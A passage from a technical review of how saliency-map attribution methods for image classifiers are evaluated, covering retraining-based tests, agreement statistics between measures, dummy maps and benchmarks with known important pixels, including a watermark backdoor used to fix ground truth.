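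A comparison without any attribution method is harder to explain away. On the bird photographs, Song and colleagues removed either random single pixels or one random rectangle of the same total area, and retrained:

| Share removed | Random pixels | One random rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

The rectangle is chosen without any information about the network, yet deleting it lowers accuracy far more than deleting randomly scattered pixels. A retrained network can fill in scattered gaps from the surrounding pixels, but it can't reconstruct a missing wing. Wang and Wang found that scattered deletions lower accuracy more when the network isn't retrained. The usual random ordering is therefore too hard a baseline for a smooth saliency map to beat without retraining, and too easy with retraining.

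This casts doubt on the lead of VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared in ROAR. Hooker and colleagues noticed that both methods seemed to remove whole objects, while the methods that did worse removed scattered pixels. Some of the lead must come from finding the object, but measuring how much would require testing random rectangles on the same images. Song and colleagues recommend publishing each map's total variation next to its ROAR score.

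### GOAR: moving the image instead of deleting pixels

Park, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)*, object to removing pixels at all. They treat an image as a point in a space with one axis per pixel, where deleting a pixel moves the point along one axis. They first argue that the result depends on the choice of axes. If two images differ in many pixels, the tester has to delete all of those pixels to remove the difference, but a single deletion would be enough if one axis ran straight from one image to the other.

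The second criticism is that the experiments either leave a pixel intact or remove it completely. Suppose two images of different classes differ by 1 in the first pixel and by 2 in the second. One saliency map scores these pixels 1 and 2, and another scores them 2 and 1. The first map describes the difference better, but both maps get the same result because the classes stay distinguishable until both pixels are removed.

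GOAR subtracts the whole saliency map from the image, in growing amounts. The result usually looks like a photograph overlaid with a faint pattern, and a retrained network could learn the pattern instead of the object. A diffusion model therefore adds some noise to the altered image and then removes it, which brings the image closer to natural ones. The tester then trains a new network and counts the images that it has misclassified at any stage so far, because further subtraction can make a class recognisable again. As in ROAR, the maps explain the original network, but the scores come from a new one.

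On MNIST, small pictures of clothing and CIFAR-10, ROAR and a retrained version of ROAD gave seven attribution methods nearly the same scores, all below random. GOAR separated the methods and ranked gradient maps and SmoothGrad highest. Without the diffusion step, GOAR also rated every method below random. That step took three to four minutes for all of CIFAR-10 on one graphics card.

One of Park and colleagues' arguments against the older tests fails because it relies on data in which every feature is equally informative. They generated points with 64 features, centred on 1 in every feature for one class and on −1 for the other, and mixed the correct gradient with growing amounts of random noise. The noisier maps scored worse on GOAR, but all the maps scored alike on ROAR and ROAD. With equally informative features, no order of removal is better than any other, so a test of rankings should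 find no difference between the maps.

GOAR measures whether a saliency map points from one class towards another, and both the signs and sizes of the map's values affect the score. This suits gradients but hardly suits Grad-CAM, whose maps show where the evidence lies, not how the colours there should change. Park and colleagues accept that deleting pixels is reasonable when the aim is to rank them by importance.

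### One classifier trained on random gaps

ROAR trains new networks for every attribution method, using images whose pixels were removed according to that method's saliency maps. The shape of the removed regions can therefore reveal the class. Training on images with randomly removed pixels prevents this and allows one network to score every method.

EVAL-X, from Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, does this by hiding each pixel with a probability of one half during training. If $r$ is the random mask and $m(x,r)$ the masked image, the network $q$ learns to maximise

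$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log q\left(y \mid m(x,r)\right)\right]$$

With unlimited data and perfect training, it would give the correct probability of the label $y$ for any set of visible pixels.

Jethani and colleagues wanted to expose a flaw in methods that train two networks together, one to select pixels and one to classify the image from them. The first network can classify the image itself and encode the answer in its choice of pixels. One such method, L2X, selected a single pixel from each MNIST digit, and its second network classified 96.0% of the digits correctly from the pixel's position. A classifier retrained on L2X's selections, as in ROAR, would learn the same code. EVAL-X, which was not trained on these selections, scored 11.4%, about the same as always answering "1".

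However, an MNIST image has 784 pixels, so hiding each one with probability one half leaves about 392 visible, with a standard deviation of 14. Training almost never includes images with only one pixel visible or with 90% visible, so both are out of distribution for the network. The low score for L2X may therefore partly reflect unfamiliar inputs, although nobody could identify a digit from one pixel anyway. To cover a full deletion curve, a tester could draw the share of hidden pixels at random for each training image.

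EVAL-X is trained on the true labels, so it tests whether the selected pixels predict the label in the data rather than testing an explanation of a particular classifier. To test such an explanation, the tester would have to train the evaluator on that classifier's predictions, and even then the evaluator would only imitate the classifier.

*F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) stays closer to the original network by fine-tuning a copy of it, which means training the copy briefly on further images with up to a share $\beta$ of their pixels removed at random. The maps still explain the original network, but the scores come from the copy.

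The test then never removes more than the copy has learned to handle. For an image with $d$ pixels, the tester takes the $s$ highest-ranked and removes a random share of them,

$$\alpha = \min\left(\alpha_0,\ \frac{\beta d}{s}\right)$$

where $\alpha_0$ is the share chosen in advance. With 1,000 pixels, $\beta = 0.1$, $\alpha_0 = 0.5$ and the top 400 pixels under test, half of them would be 200, but the limit is 100, so the tester removes a quarter.

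To check the measure, Zheng and colleagues took one attribution method at a time and replaced more and more of its maps with noise, in six steps. More noise should make a map worse, so the correct ranking of the six versions is known. The table shows the rank correlation between each measure and the correct ranking when the top-ranked pixels were removed first. In their convention, −1 is perfect and 1 means that the measure ranked the noisiest maps as best.

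| Maps and dataset | Plain deletion | ROAR | Random removal, no fine-tuning | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad-Squared, CIFAR-100 | −0.68 | −0.66 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Grad-CAM, CIFAR-100 | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.20 | −0.60 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, Tiny ImageNet | −0.69 | −0.83 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Grad-CAM, Tiny ImageNet | −0.97 | 0.63 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

In three of the four rows, removing a random part of the top pixels was enough to produce the correct ranking. Fine-tuning helped only in the fourth, Grad-CAM on CIFAR-100, where the ranking was still imperfect. When the lowest-ranked pixels were removed first, all four measures gave the correct ranking in every row.

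ROAR gives better scores to noisy Grad-CAM maps, the reverse of the bias towards blurry maps. Leakage could explain this if the shape of Grad-CAM's smooth regions reveals the class and noise destroys that shape. Zheng and colleagues also suspect leakage, as well as incomplete convergence during retraining. Their check is limited, because a measure that distinguishes a map from a noisier copy may still not compare two different attribution methods fairly.

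*Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers* (2022) removed random patches from a transformer's input and measured how far its predictions moved from those for the full image. With most ways of removing patches, the predictions stayed close as long as less than 25% of the patches were missing. Above that, the transformer needed fine-tuning on images with missing patches.

### Explaining the network that has learned to cope

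Fine-tuning the classifier before computing the saliency maps avoids a mismatch between the network that the maps explain and the network that produces the scores. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024) do this for ImageNet in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*. They divide each image into 16 patches and fine-tune a network for 30 epochs with one random patch blanked out in half of the training images.

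Their test deletes each patch on its own and restores it before deleting the next, so no damage accumulates and every test image resembles the training images. They record how far the class logit falls for each patch, add up the map's scores within each patch, and calculate the rank correlation between the two lists. The average over the images is the in-domain single-deletion score, where 1 is best. Unlike a deletion AUC, it doesn't change if a network becomes more or less confident overall, so it can be used to compare networks.

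Using the fine-tuned network to study the original requires knowing how much fine-tuning changed it. For a ResNet-50, fine-tuning raised accuracy on intact images slightly, from 76.12% to 76.92%. With the most damaging patch removed from each image, accuracy rose from 41.94% to 53.97%. The target-class probabilities from the original and fine-tuned versions differed by 0.049 on average, compared with 0.133 between a ResNet-50 and a VGG-16. The two versions' Grad-CAM maps were also much more alike than those of the two architectures. The fine-tuned network is therefore similar to the original, though these averages could hide larger changes on individual images.

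Hesse and colleagues ranked 23 attribution methods and found that the ranking barely depended on what replaced the removed patch. When they repeated the fine-tuning and the test with noise as the replacement, the rank correlation with the original ranking was 0.99. With blur, it was 0.96. Picard and colleagues found far less stable deletion rankings with an unchanged network, but Hesse and colleagues removed only one patch, which is a much milder test. Fine-tuning itself made a moderate difference, since the rankings with and without it had a correlation of 0.89.

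Among methods that work on any network, a version of Integrated Gradients that uses random images as references scored highest on the ResNet-50, at 0.25. BagNet-33, a network built to be explainable, reached 0.797. It adds up evidence from small regions of the image, so the effect of deleting one patch is close to that patch's own contribution. The single-deletion score suits this design, but the gap is too large to dismiss for that reason.

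Taking absolute values made the better maps worse, whereas squaring had helped in ROAR. Hesse and colleagues found a likely reason by running an ordinary cumulative deletion test in two ways. Absolute values did better when they used maps of the intact image, but the signed versions of Integrated Gradients did better when they computed a new map after every step. Signs seem to be reliable for small changes to the image, but not once most of it has been deleted.

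Deleting one patch at a time misses redundant evidence, such as the two eyes in the earlier example. If the eyes lie in different patches, a map that marks neither as important does not lose points for it. Hesse and colleagues accept this limitation to keep the approximation simple. Smaller patches would give more detail, but with 64 patches most methods scored between 0 and 0.06.

*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) extends the idea to text. It fine-tunes RoBERTa, a language model, with some words masked, so that missing words become a normal part of its input, and reports no loss of performance on 16 datasets. The fine-tuned model can therefore replace the ordinary one, so that the explanations and the deletion test apply to the same model people use.

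## Studies of whether the measures agree with one another

The tests described so far often rank the same attribution methods differently. Several groups have measured the extent of this disagreement with statistics from psychological testing, where several examiners may grade the same candidates on several tests. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, ask three questions about a measure of faithfulness:

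- Does it rank the attribution methods in the same order on every image?
- Do the scores of different methods rise and fall together from one image to the next?
- Do different measures agree about the same maps?

Researchers can't check directly whether a measure is correct, because nobody has the true saliency maps. A correct measure must give consistent results, but consistency doesn't prove that a measure is correct.

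### Two statistics for agreement

Spearman's rank correlation compares two rankings. If $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of item $i$, and there are $n$ items without ties, it is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Spearman's rank correlation $\rho$ is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for opposite ones and around 0 for unrelated ones. For example, two measures might score one method's maps of four images, with the first ranking the images 1, 2, 3, 4 and the second ranking them 2, 1, 3, 4. The squared differences between the ranks add up to 2, so $\rho = 1 - 12/60 = 0.8$.

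Krippendorff's alpha compares any number of rankings at once:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ measures how much the rankings differ, and $D_e$ measures how much random rankings would differ. Suppose a measure ranks three methods on three images:

| Image | Method A | Method B | Method C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Each method has three ranks, which form three pairs, so the three methods give nine pairs. The squared differences within these pairs add up to 4, so $D_o = 4/9$. Two ranks picked at random from the whole table have an average squared difference of 1.5, which is $D_e$. Alpha is therefore about 0.70. If the order were completely reversed for the third image, alpha would be −0.19.

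With many images and no ties, alpha nearly equals the average Spearman correlation between the rankings for pairs of images. Tomsett and colleagues note that researchers often treat alpha values below 0.65 as unreliable.

### One small network, four methods and an edge detector

Tomsett and colleagues trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 to 86% accuracy and tested four attribution methods on all 10,000 test images. The methods were gradient maps, gradient times input, deep Taylor decomposition (a relative of LRP) and DeepSHAP, which estimates Shapley values with DeepLIFT. As a control, they added an edge detector, whose output does not depend on the network.

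They calculated AOPC in both MoRF and LeRF order, removing up to 100 of an image's 1,024 pixels one at a time. They also replaced 100 randomly chosen pixels individually and correlated each pixel's saliency score with the resulting drop in probability. They ran every test with the dataset's mean colour as the replacement and again with random colours.

The table shows alpha for each measure, with AOPC taken after 100 pixels:

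| Measure | Mean colour | Random colours | Mean colour, no edge detector | Random colours, no edge detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOPC, MoRF | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| AOPC, LeRF | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Single-pixel correlation | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.09 |

All the values are well below 0.65. The highest owes something to the edge detector, which MoRF ranked low on most images.

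When alpha is low, the average ranking of saliency methods predicts the ranking on a new image poorly, but the average itself can still be stable. If the rankings on two images correlate at only 0.1, average rankings from two separate sets of 100 images should still correlate at about 0.92, by the Spearman–Brown formula. A low alpha is therefore less of a problem for a researcher choosing a method for a whole dataset than for a doctor looking at the map of one scan.

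The scores of different saliency methods were fairly well correlated under MoRF, with averages between 0.47 and 0.67 when the edge detector was left out. For the single-pixel measure, the average correlations were only 0.13 to 0.18. Higher correlations are not clearly better, however, because a measure that ignored the saliency map and scored only the image would reach a perfect 1.

On the third question, gradient times input ranked first under MoRF when deleted pixels were replaced with the mean colour, and DeepSHAP ranked first when they were replaced with random colours. LeRF nearly reversed the order, with the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition doing best, DeepSHAP third and gradient times input last.

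Tomsett and colleagues give two reasons for the results under LeRF, which deletes the lowest-scored pixels first. An edge detector gives low scores to large areas of even colour, and painting those areas with the mean colour removes little that identifies the object. Gradient times input and DeepSHAP also produce negative scores, so LeRF starts with the pixels that supposedly count against the class. The network had more than 99% confidence on 59% of the images, so deleting such pixels could hardly raise the probability. On the 1,600 images with confidence of 80% or less, gradient times input and DeepSHAP both beat a random ordering under LeRF.

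They also correlated the measures across images, separately for each kind of map:

| Measures compared | Gradient | Gradient times input | DeepSHAP | Deep Taylor | Edge detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoRF and LeRF | 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| Single-pixel and MoRF | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| Single-pixel and LeRF | −0.11 | −0.14 | −0.09 | −0.22 | −0.09 |
| MoRF with mean and random colours | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.57 |

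AOPC measures the drop in the classifier's score, so a good map has a high AOPC under MoRF and a low one under LeRF. The positive numbers in the first row therefore mean disagreement, and the negative numbers in the third row mean weak agreement.

One likely cause is that the classifier stops recognizing some images after almost any pixel deletion. Their class scores drop sharply whether the most or least relevant pixels are deleted first, which counts as a good result under MoRF and a bad one under LeRF. Saliency maps for frog images fit this pattern, generally scoring better on MoRF and worse on LeRF than maps for other classes.

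Tomsett and colleagues present these results as an illustration from one network rather than a general law, and they recommend running the same checks on one's own data.

### Measures that use the scores as well as the order

The measures disagree partly because they use different information from the saliency map. The single-pixel correlation uses the saliency scores, while AOPC uses only their order. In *Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods*, Gomez, Fréour and Mouchère (2022) criticise deletion and insertion for ignoring the scores.

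They also object that the tests use out-of-distribution images. They plotted a ResNet50's internal representations of 100 bird photographs during both tests, next to those of 500 intact photographs. When 40% of a photograph was blacked out, its representation was already far from those of the intact photographs. The representations of blurred photographs also moved away, but less.

Their Deletion Correlation runs the usual deletion test but compares each drop in the class score with the saliency score of the region just removed:

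$$\text{DC} = \text{corr}(s_k, v_k), \qquad v_k = c_k - c_{k+1}$$

where $s_k$ is the region's saliency score and $c_k$ and $c_{k+1}$ are the class scores before and after its removal. Insertion Correlation does the same with the gains as regions return to a blurred image.

In the earlier example with three regions, the probability fell by 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2. A map that scores the regions 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25 gets a Deletion Correlation of 0.94, and a map that scores them 0.98, 0.015 and 0.005 gets 0.51, although both maps have the same deletion AUC.

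Gomez and colleagues want a region that matters twice as much to have twice the score. A correlation doesn't fully test this, because adding a constant to every score changes the ratios but not the correlation. The drop in probability when a region is removed also depends on which regions were removed before it, so a region removed after the probability has reached zero appears to have no effect.

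Their third measure, Sparsity, is the map's highest score divided by its mean score, after rescaling the scores to run from 0 to 1. It describes how concentrated the map is and doesn't involve the classifier.

The table shows five attribution methods on the bird photographs. Score-CAM, Ablation-CAM and Grad-CAM++ are all relatives of Grad-CAM.

| Method | Deletion AUC | Insertion AUC | Deletion Correlation | Insertion Correlation | Sparsity |
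|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.0161 | 0.21 | 0.35 | −0.07 | 6.73 |
| Score-CAM | 0.0207 | 0.27 | 0.32 | −0.05 | 5.96 |
| Ablation-CAM | 0.0215 | 0.26 | 0.36 | −0.04 | 8.54 |
| RISE | 0.0279 | 0.18 | 0.57 | −0.11 | 6.63 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.0286 | 0.16 | 0.35 | −0.12 | 5.28 |

Grad-CAM++ scores best on deletion, Score-CAM on insertion and RISE on Deletion Correlation. Insertion Correlation is close to zero for all the methods, perhaps because a classifier needs several regions before it recognises anything, so inserting the top-ranked regions first raises the class score little. Gomez and colleagues don't treat the low values as failures, because the methods weren't designed to produce proportional scores.

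### Correlating over images or over methods

Three larger studies seem to contradict one another until one looks at what they correlated.

In *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022) tested 14 methods on 256 correctly classified images from each of eight datasets. Most pairs of measures had low correlations. Versions of the same measure with different replacement values had much higher correlations, from 0.54 to 0.92 on ImageNet. The researchers concluded that these versions are largely redundant.

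Vandersmissen and Oramas (2024), in *On the Coherency of Quantitative Evaluation of Visual Explanations*, compared eight methods on ImageNet and also found that the settings mattered little. The versions of deletion they report correlated with one another at 0.87 to 0.97, and the versions of insertion at 0.78 to 0.95. To compare different measures, they reversed the scale where necessary so that a positive correlation always means agreement. Deletion and insertion correlated at −0.64 to −0.72, and deletion and ROAD at 0.70 to 0.93. They interpret the negative correlations as a sign that deletion and insertion reflect opposite notions of a good explanation.

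Both studies calculated the correlations across images, separately for each attribution method, so differences between the images partly determine the results. Suppose two images have curves of the same shape, but the class probability is five times as high throughout for the first image. The first might have a deletion AUC of 0.10 and an insertion AUC of 0.60, and the second 0.02 and 0.12. The second looks better on deletion and worse on insertion, although the maps are equally good. Vandersmissen and Oramas explained the true class even when the network had predicted another, and their ResNet-50 was right on only 75.6% of the images, so many curves must have started low.

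Finding the best method requires comparing the rankings of methods, which is possible with the averages that Vandersmissen and Oramas publish for ResNet-50. AdaSISE is a variant of RISE that takes its masks from the classifier's feature maps, and TAME trains an extra network to produce the saliency maps.

| Method | Deletion AUC (lower is better) | Insertion AUC (higher is better) | ROAD (lower is better) |
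|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.059 | 0.500 | 0.292 |
| LRP | 0.071 | 0.603 | 0.199 |
| Occlusion | 0.088 | 0.501 | 0.238 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.101 | 0.387 | 0.447 |
| AdaSISE | 0.129 | 0.635 | 0.166 |
| RISE | 0.134 | 0.642 | 0.170 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.169 | 0.616 | 0.201 |
| TAME | 0.176 | 0.611 | 0.206 |

Across the eight methods, the rank correlation between deletion and insertion is −0.62, so these two still disagree. ROAD's ranking correlates at −0.33 with deletion and 0.90 with insertion, whereas across images ROAD agreed with deletion and disagreed with insertion. Eight methods are too few to conclude much from the −0.33, but it is far below the 0.70 to 0.93 found across images. Vandersmissen and Oramas suggest that simpler deletion tests can replace ROAD when time is short, but their own averages are evidence against this when the goal is to rank methods.

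Stassin, Englebert and colleagues, in *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods for Computer Vision*, tested whether 14 measures rank methods alike. They scored nine attribution methods and three dummy maps on 2,000 images each from ImageNet and CIFAR-10, averaged each method's scores over the images, and compared the resulting rankings with Kendall's τ. A τ of 0.9 means that two measures put 95% of all pairs of methods in the same order.

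Two measures of how simple a saliency map is had correlations of 0.94 to 1 with each other. Two measures of how much a map changes when the image changes slightly had correlations of 0.88 to 1. No pair of the six faithfulness measures correlated significantly on every network and dataset. Pixel flipping and a version of it that removes patches had a correlation of 0.79 on CIFAR-10 but no significant correlation on ImageNet.

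The choice of what to correlate also explains the conflicting advice on replacement values, because two versions of a test can rank images similarly by difficulty but rank methods differently. Stassin and colleagues found that agreement between pixel flipping's rankings under different replacement values was sometimes below 0.2, and they recommend testing several values. Gevaert and colleagues instead recommend choosing one that suits the data.

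Gevaert and colleagues also warn that results from one dataset may not hold on another. DeepSHAP scored better than DeepLIFT, which needs much less computation, on 60–80% of ImageNet images under most measures, but the two were close on CIFAR-10, and DeepLIFT scored better on most MNIST images. They advise developers to run a small pilot study on their own images and keep the measures with a high alpha and low correlations with one another. Choosing measures with low correlations avoids collecting the same information twice. Choosing measures with a high alpha is riskier, because a measure that always ranked the blurriest map first would have a perfect alpha.

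### Maps that ignore the classifier

The dummy maps in the study by Stassin and colleagues were random noise, the output of an edge detector and a bright spot in the centre of the image. None of them depends on the classifier, so a good faithfulness measure should rank them at or near the bottom.

No faithfulness measure ranked all three dummy maps poorly on every network and dataset. Pixel flipping and its patch version both ranked the random map highly on ResNet-50. A measure that checks whether the class probability keeps rising as increasingly important pixels are restored ranked the central spot, another dummy map, best on one dataset and worst on another. On VGG-16, the average ranks of all the maps were so close that the measures hardly separated real methods from dummies.

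Some of these failures are more serious than others. A random map contains no information about the image or the network, so if it beats an established method, either that method is worse than chance or the measure is faulty. Wang and Wang found that scattered deletions do extra damage to an unchanged network, so a faulty measure is the more likely explanation when single pixels are deleted.

A saliency map that marks only the center of the image may score well because photographers tend to put the object in the middle. An edge detector's output can also overlap with the evidence the network uses, since networks respond to edges. The good scores of these two maps show that a map can do well without describing the network, but some of the pixels they mark may still matter to it.

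### Why sharp maps win on deletion and diffuse maps on insertion

In the table of eight methods, the four with the best deletion scores include Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which assign high saliency to scattered single pixels. The other four, RISE, AdaSISE, Grad-CAM and TAME, produce coarse maps and have the best insertion scores. Gevaert and colleagues found a similar split, with Grad-CAM doing well on some measures and DeepLIFT, DeepSHAP and a relative of Integrated Gradients doing well on others.

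Novello, Fel and Vigouroux (2022), in *Making Sense of Dependence*, explain the split between deletion and insertion by where each test starts. Deletion starts from the full image, so a map does well if removing its few highest-scored pixels is enough to break the prediction. Insertion starts from an empty image, and the classifier has to recognise the object from the pixels restored so far, which include useful secondary details if the map spreads its high scores.

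They tested this with their own attribution method, HSIC, which hides random patches and measures how strongly the output depends on whether each patch is visible. The number of patches controls how sharp the map is. On 1,000 ImageNet images and a small network called MobileNetV2, the scores were:

| Grid | Deletion AUC (lower is better) | Insertion AUC (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 by 6 | 0.097 | 0.402 |
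| 9 by 9 | 0.092 | 0.354 |
| 10 by 10 | 0.090 | 0.340 |

A finer grid improved deletion by 7% and worsened insertion by 15%. This result supports the explanation, but a finer grid also has more patches to estimate, so its maps may be noisier, which could account for part of the loss on insertion.

Vandersmissen and Oramas changed the sharpness more directly, by blurring finished maps. For Integrated Gradients, blurring improved the insertion AUC from 0.500 to 0.550 but worsened the deletion AUC from 0.059 to 0.134. For SmoothGrad, insertion improved from 0.387 to 0.565 and deletion worsened only from 0.101 to 0.109. ROAD scores improved for both methods, which is consistent with ROAD's agreement with insertion across the eight methods.

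Novello and colleagues prefer deletion because the images in its most important stages stay close to the original. The argument is sensible, but it also favors their method, HSIC, which on ResNet50 beats RISE on deletion (0.105 against 0.114) but loses clearly on insertion (0.481 against 0.554). Stassin and colleagues suggest using faithfulness measures only to compare methods that produce similar maps, such as gradient methods or relatives of Grad-CAM.

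### Nine measures and a current dispute

A recent dispute over Integrated Gradients shows how much a conclusion can depend on the measure. Some newer versions replace its straight path from a black image with a curved path made by a generative model. Kavak and Wachinger (2026), in *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, tested whether the curved path is worth the extra computation, using three datasets, two networks and nine measures. Five of the measures assess faithfulness, three check whether high scores fall on the object, and RandomLogit checks whether the map changes when the method is applied to a different class.

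The table shows some of the averages. Monotonicity Correlation is a rank correlation between the scores of groups of pixels and the effects of altering those pixels.

| Map | Deletion AUC (lower is better) | Insertion AUC (higher is better) | Monotonicity Correlation (higher is better) | RandomLogit (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight paths from 16 noise images | 0.090 | 0.458 | 0.358 | 0.400 |
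| 16 random paths from one noise image | 0.099 | 0.417 | 0.230 | 0.545 |
| Generative path, PixelDiT model | 0.136 | 0.335 | 0.277 | 0.585 |
| Gradient times input | 0.199 | 0.293 | 0.375 | 0.620 |
| Integrated Gradients, black image | 0.264 | 0.277 | 0.203 | 0.612 |
| Gradient, absolute values | 0.280 | 0.346 | 0.252 | 0.562 |

Averaging straight paths from 16 noise images needs no generative model. It came first on seven of the nine measures and second on the other two, so its high ranking hardly depends on which measure is used.

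How well the rankings agree depends on which measures are compared. Across the 13 maps tested on both networks, the deletion and insertion rankings have a correlation of 0.78, but the deletion and Monotonicity Correlation rankings have a correlation of only 0.08. For example, gradient times input ranks eighth on deletion and first on Monotonicity Correlation, while averaging random paths from one noise image ranks second on deletion and tenth on Monotonicity Correlation.

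Deletion and insertion agree here, though they disagreed on the eight methods in Vandersmissen and Oramas. All 13 maps here come from pixel gradients, so they differ much less in sharpness than the maps from those eight methods. This supports the advice to compare only similar methods with one another.

Evidence on whether curved paths help is mixed. Kavak and Wachinger compared each generative path with a straight line between the same two images. For a diffusion model, the straight line won 33 of 48 tests and lost 3. For PixelDiT, the straight line won 10 tests, the curved path won 13, and 25 showed no clear difference. The curved path won all six tests on Monotonicity Correlation there, and the straight line won all six on RandomLogit. Kavak and Wachinger stress that 35 of the 48 PixelDiT tests show either no clear difference or a win for the straight line, but the curved path won slightly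 more of the tests that had a clear winner.

Deconvolution shows the risk of relying on deletion alone. Its deletion AUC of 0.158 is better than the 0.264 of ordinary Integrated Gradients (lower is better), although the comparison is rough because deconvolution was run on only one of the two networks. But its RandomLogit score is 0.9999, so its map is almost the same whichever class it is supposed to explain.

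### Telling an error from a different question

Some measures should disagree because they test different things. In the study by Vandersmissen and Oramas, the pointing game, which checks whether a map's highest score falls inside a box around the object, correlated weakly with deletion, insertion and ROAD (between −0.22 and 0.09). They conclude that it is a poor measure of explanation quality. It is a poor measure of faithfulness, since a classifier may use the background, but it is still useful for testing whether a map locates the object.

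Stability is also a separate property. The central spot gets a perfect stability score because it never changes, but it gives the user no information about the network.

Deletion and insertion are more closely related, because both aim to measure faithfulness. Deletion tests which pixels the prediction needs, and insertion tests which pixels are enough to produce it. When evidence is redundant, like the two eyes in the earlier example, the results differ even if the classifier handles every altered image sensibly. Gevaert and colleagues suggest a link to the distinction between necessary and sufficient causes. Disagreement between the two tests therefore doesn't prove that either is faulty.

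A disagreement between two measures is more likely to reflect a fault in one of them if it disappears after a change that doesn't alter what they are meant to test. For example, Average Drop, which dims each pixel according to its saliency score, and insertion both test whether the highlighted pixels are enough. Yet their correlation across images was −0.35 for both Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. Vandersmissen and Oramas suspected that dimming distorts the colours. When they kept the top half of the pixels intact and removed the rest, the correlations rose to 0.24 and 0.23, respectively. The images and maps were the same, so the earlier disagreement came largely from the dimming.

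Counting the measures on which a method scores best mixes both kinds of disagreement. In the ImageNet example that Gevaert and colleagues use to illustrate their guidelines, Grad-CAM beats DeepSHAP on most of the selected measures but does much worse on two, one that deletes whole segments of the image and one that counts how many pixels must be removed before the prediction changes. Someone who wants to know what would change a prediction should give those two more weight than all the others.

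## Tests in which the important pixels are known

Agreement between measures can't show that any of them is correct. A stronger check is to use cases where the correct ranking is known and compare the ranking from deletion with it.

The designer of the images knows which pixels carry information about the label, but a trained network may ignore some of them or use others as well, such as the suppressor variables in ROAR's check on artificial data. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) therefore set the network's weights by hand instead of training it. They present this as a sanity check, since an attribution method that fails on such a network may also be unreliable on real ones. However, a network whose weights people can set by hand is very different from one that has learned to classify photographs.

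### Reading the answer from a decision tree

Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024), in *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, use decision trees, which people can read. They trained the trees on artificial images of circles, squares and crosses to predict a number calculated from the count of each shape. A tree tests one pixel after another, and each result determines which pixel it tests next. Changing pixels outside this path doesn't affect the prediction as long as the pixels on the path keep their values, so the saliency map scores only the pixels on the path.

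They then tested this map with region perturbation, where it scored 0.22 on images with a black background and 0.23 on images with a textured one. They had expected a score of 1 and concluded that existing measures are too unreliable for real use.

That conclusion doesn't follow for region perturbation, because AOPC depends on how far the output can fall and so has no fixed perfect score. The path also shows which pixels matter but not the best order for deleting them. Replacing a pixel with black changes nothing if black leads to the same branch. Most importantly, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues scored only the correct map, so their results don't show whether region perturbation would have ranked it above a wrong one.

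Another of their measures correlates the importance of the removed pixels with the change in the output. This score does have a maximum of 1, and it fell from 0.79 on black backgrounds to 0.30 on textured ones. They attribute the drop to out-of-distribution images, but the two datasets also produced different trees.

### Planting a trigger

A backdoor is a hidden rule that a network learns from tampered training data. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, use one to fix in advance which pixels decide the prediction. They add a watermark, called the trigger, to 10% of the training images and label all of those images as one target class, regardless of their content. The trained network assigns almost any image with the watermark to that class.

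They check this by comparing the backdoored network with an ordinary one. The table shows the results for a half-transparent watermark:

| Dataset | Watermarked images assigned to the target class, ordinary network | The same, backdoored network | Accuracy on clean images, ordinary network | The same, backdoored network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.8% | 100% | 94.3% | 92.8% |
| Traffic signs | 0.1% | 100% | 97.3% | 97.0% |
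| ImageNet | 0.0% | 99.8% | 72.4% | 71.7% |

The watermark is therefore enough to determine the class, but only because of the training. The figures don't show that the network uses the whole watermark. If it relied on one corner, a map that marked only that corner would be correct but score poorly on trigger recall, the share of the trigger's pixels that a map ranks near the top. Overlap with the trigger also can't distinguish a near miss from a distant one, so *BayLIME* (2020), which evaluates a variant of LIME with both deletion and planted triggers, adds a second measure.

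Yang and colleagues' main test avoids the problem of the unused corner. An attribution method explains the target class for a watermarked image, and the tester restores the highest-ranked pixels to their values in the clean image. This is a deletion test with unusually good replacement values, because they come from the same image without the watermark. The attack success rate is the share of images that the network still assigns to the target class after restoration, so a lower rate indicates a better attribution method. Yang and colleagues accept that a small shift in distribution remains, because partly restored images contain fragments of the watermark and the network didn't see such fragments in training.

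They also measure how far the logits return to normal. If $x$ is the clean image, $\tilde{x}$ the watermarked one and $\hat{x}$ the partly restored one, the fractional changes for the target class $t$ and the true class $y$ are

$$T = \frac{f_t(\hat{x}) - f_t(x)}{f_t(\tilde{x}) - f_t(x)}, \qquad Y = \frac{f_y(\hat{x}) - f_y(\tilde{x})}{f_y(x) - f_y(\tilde{x})}$$

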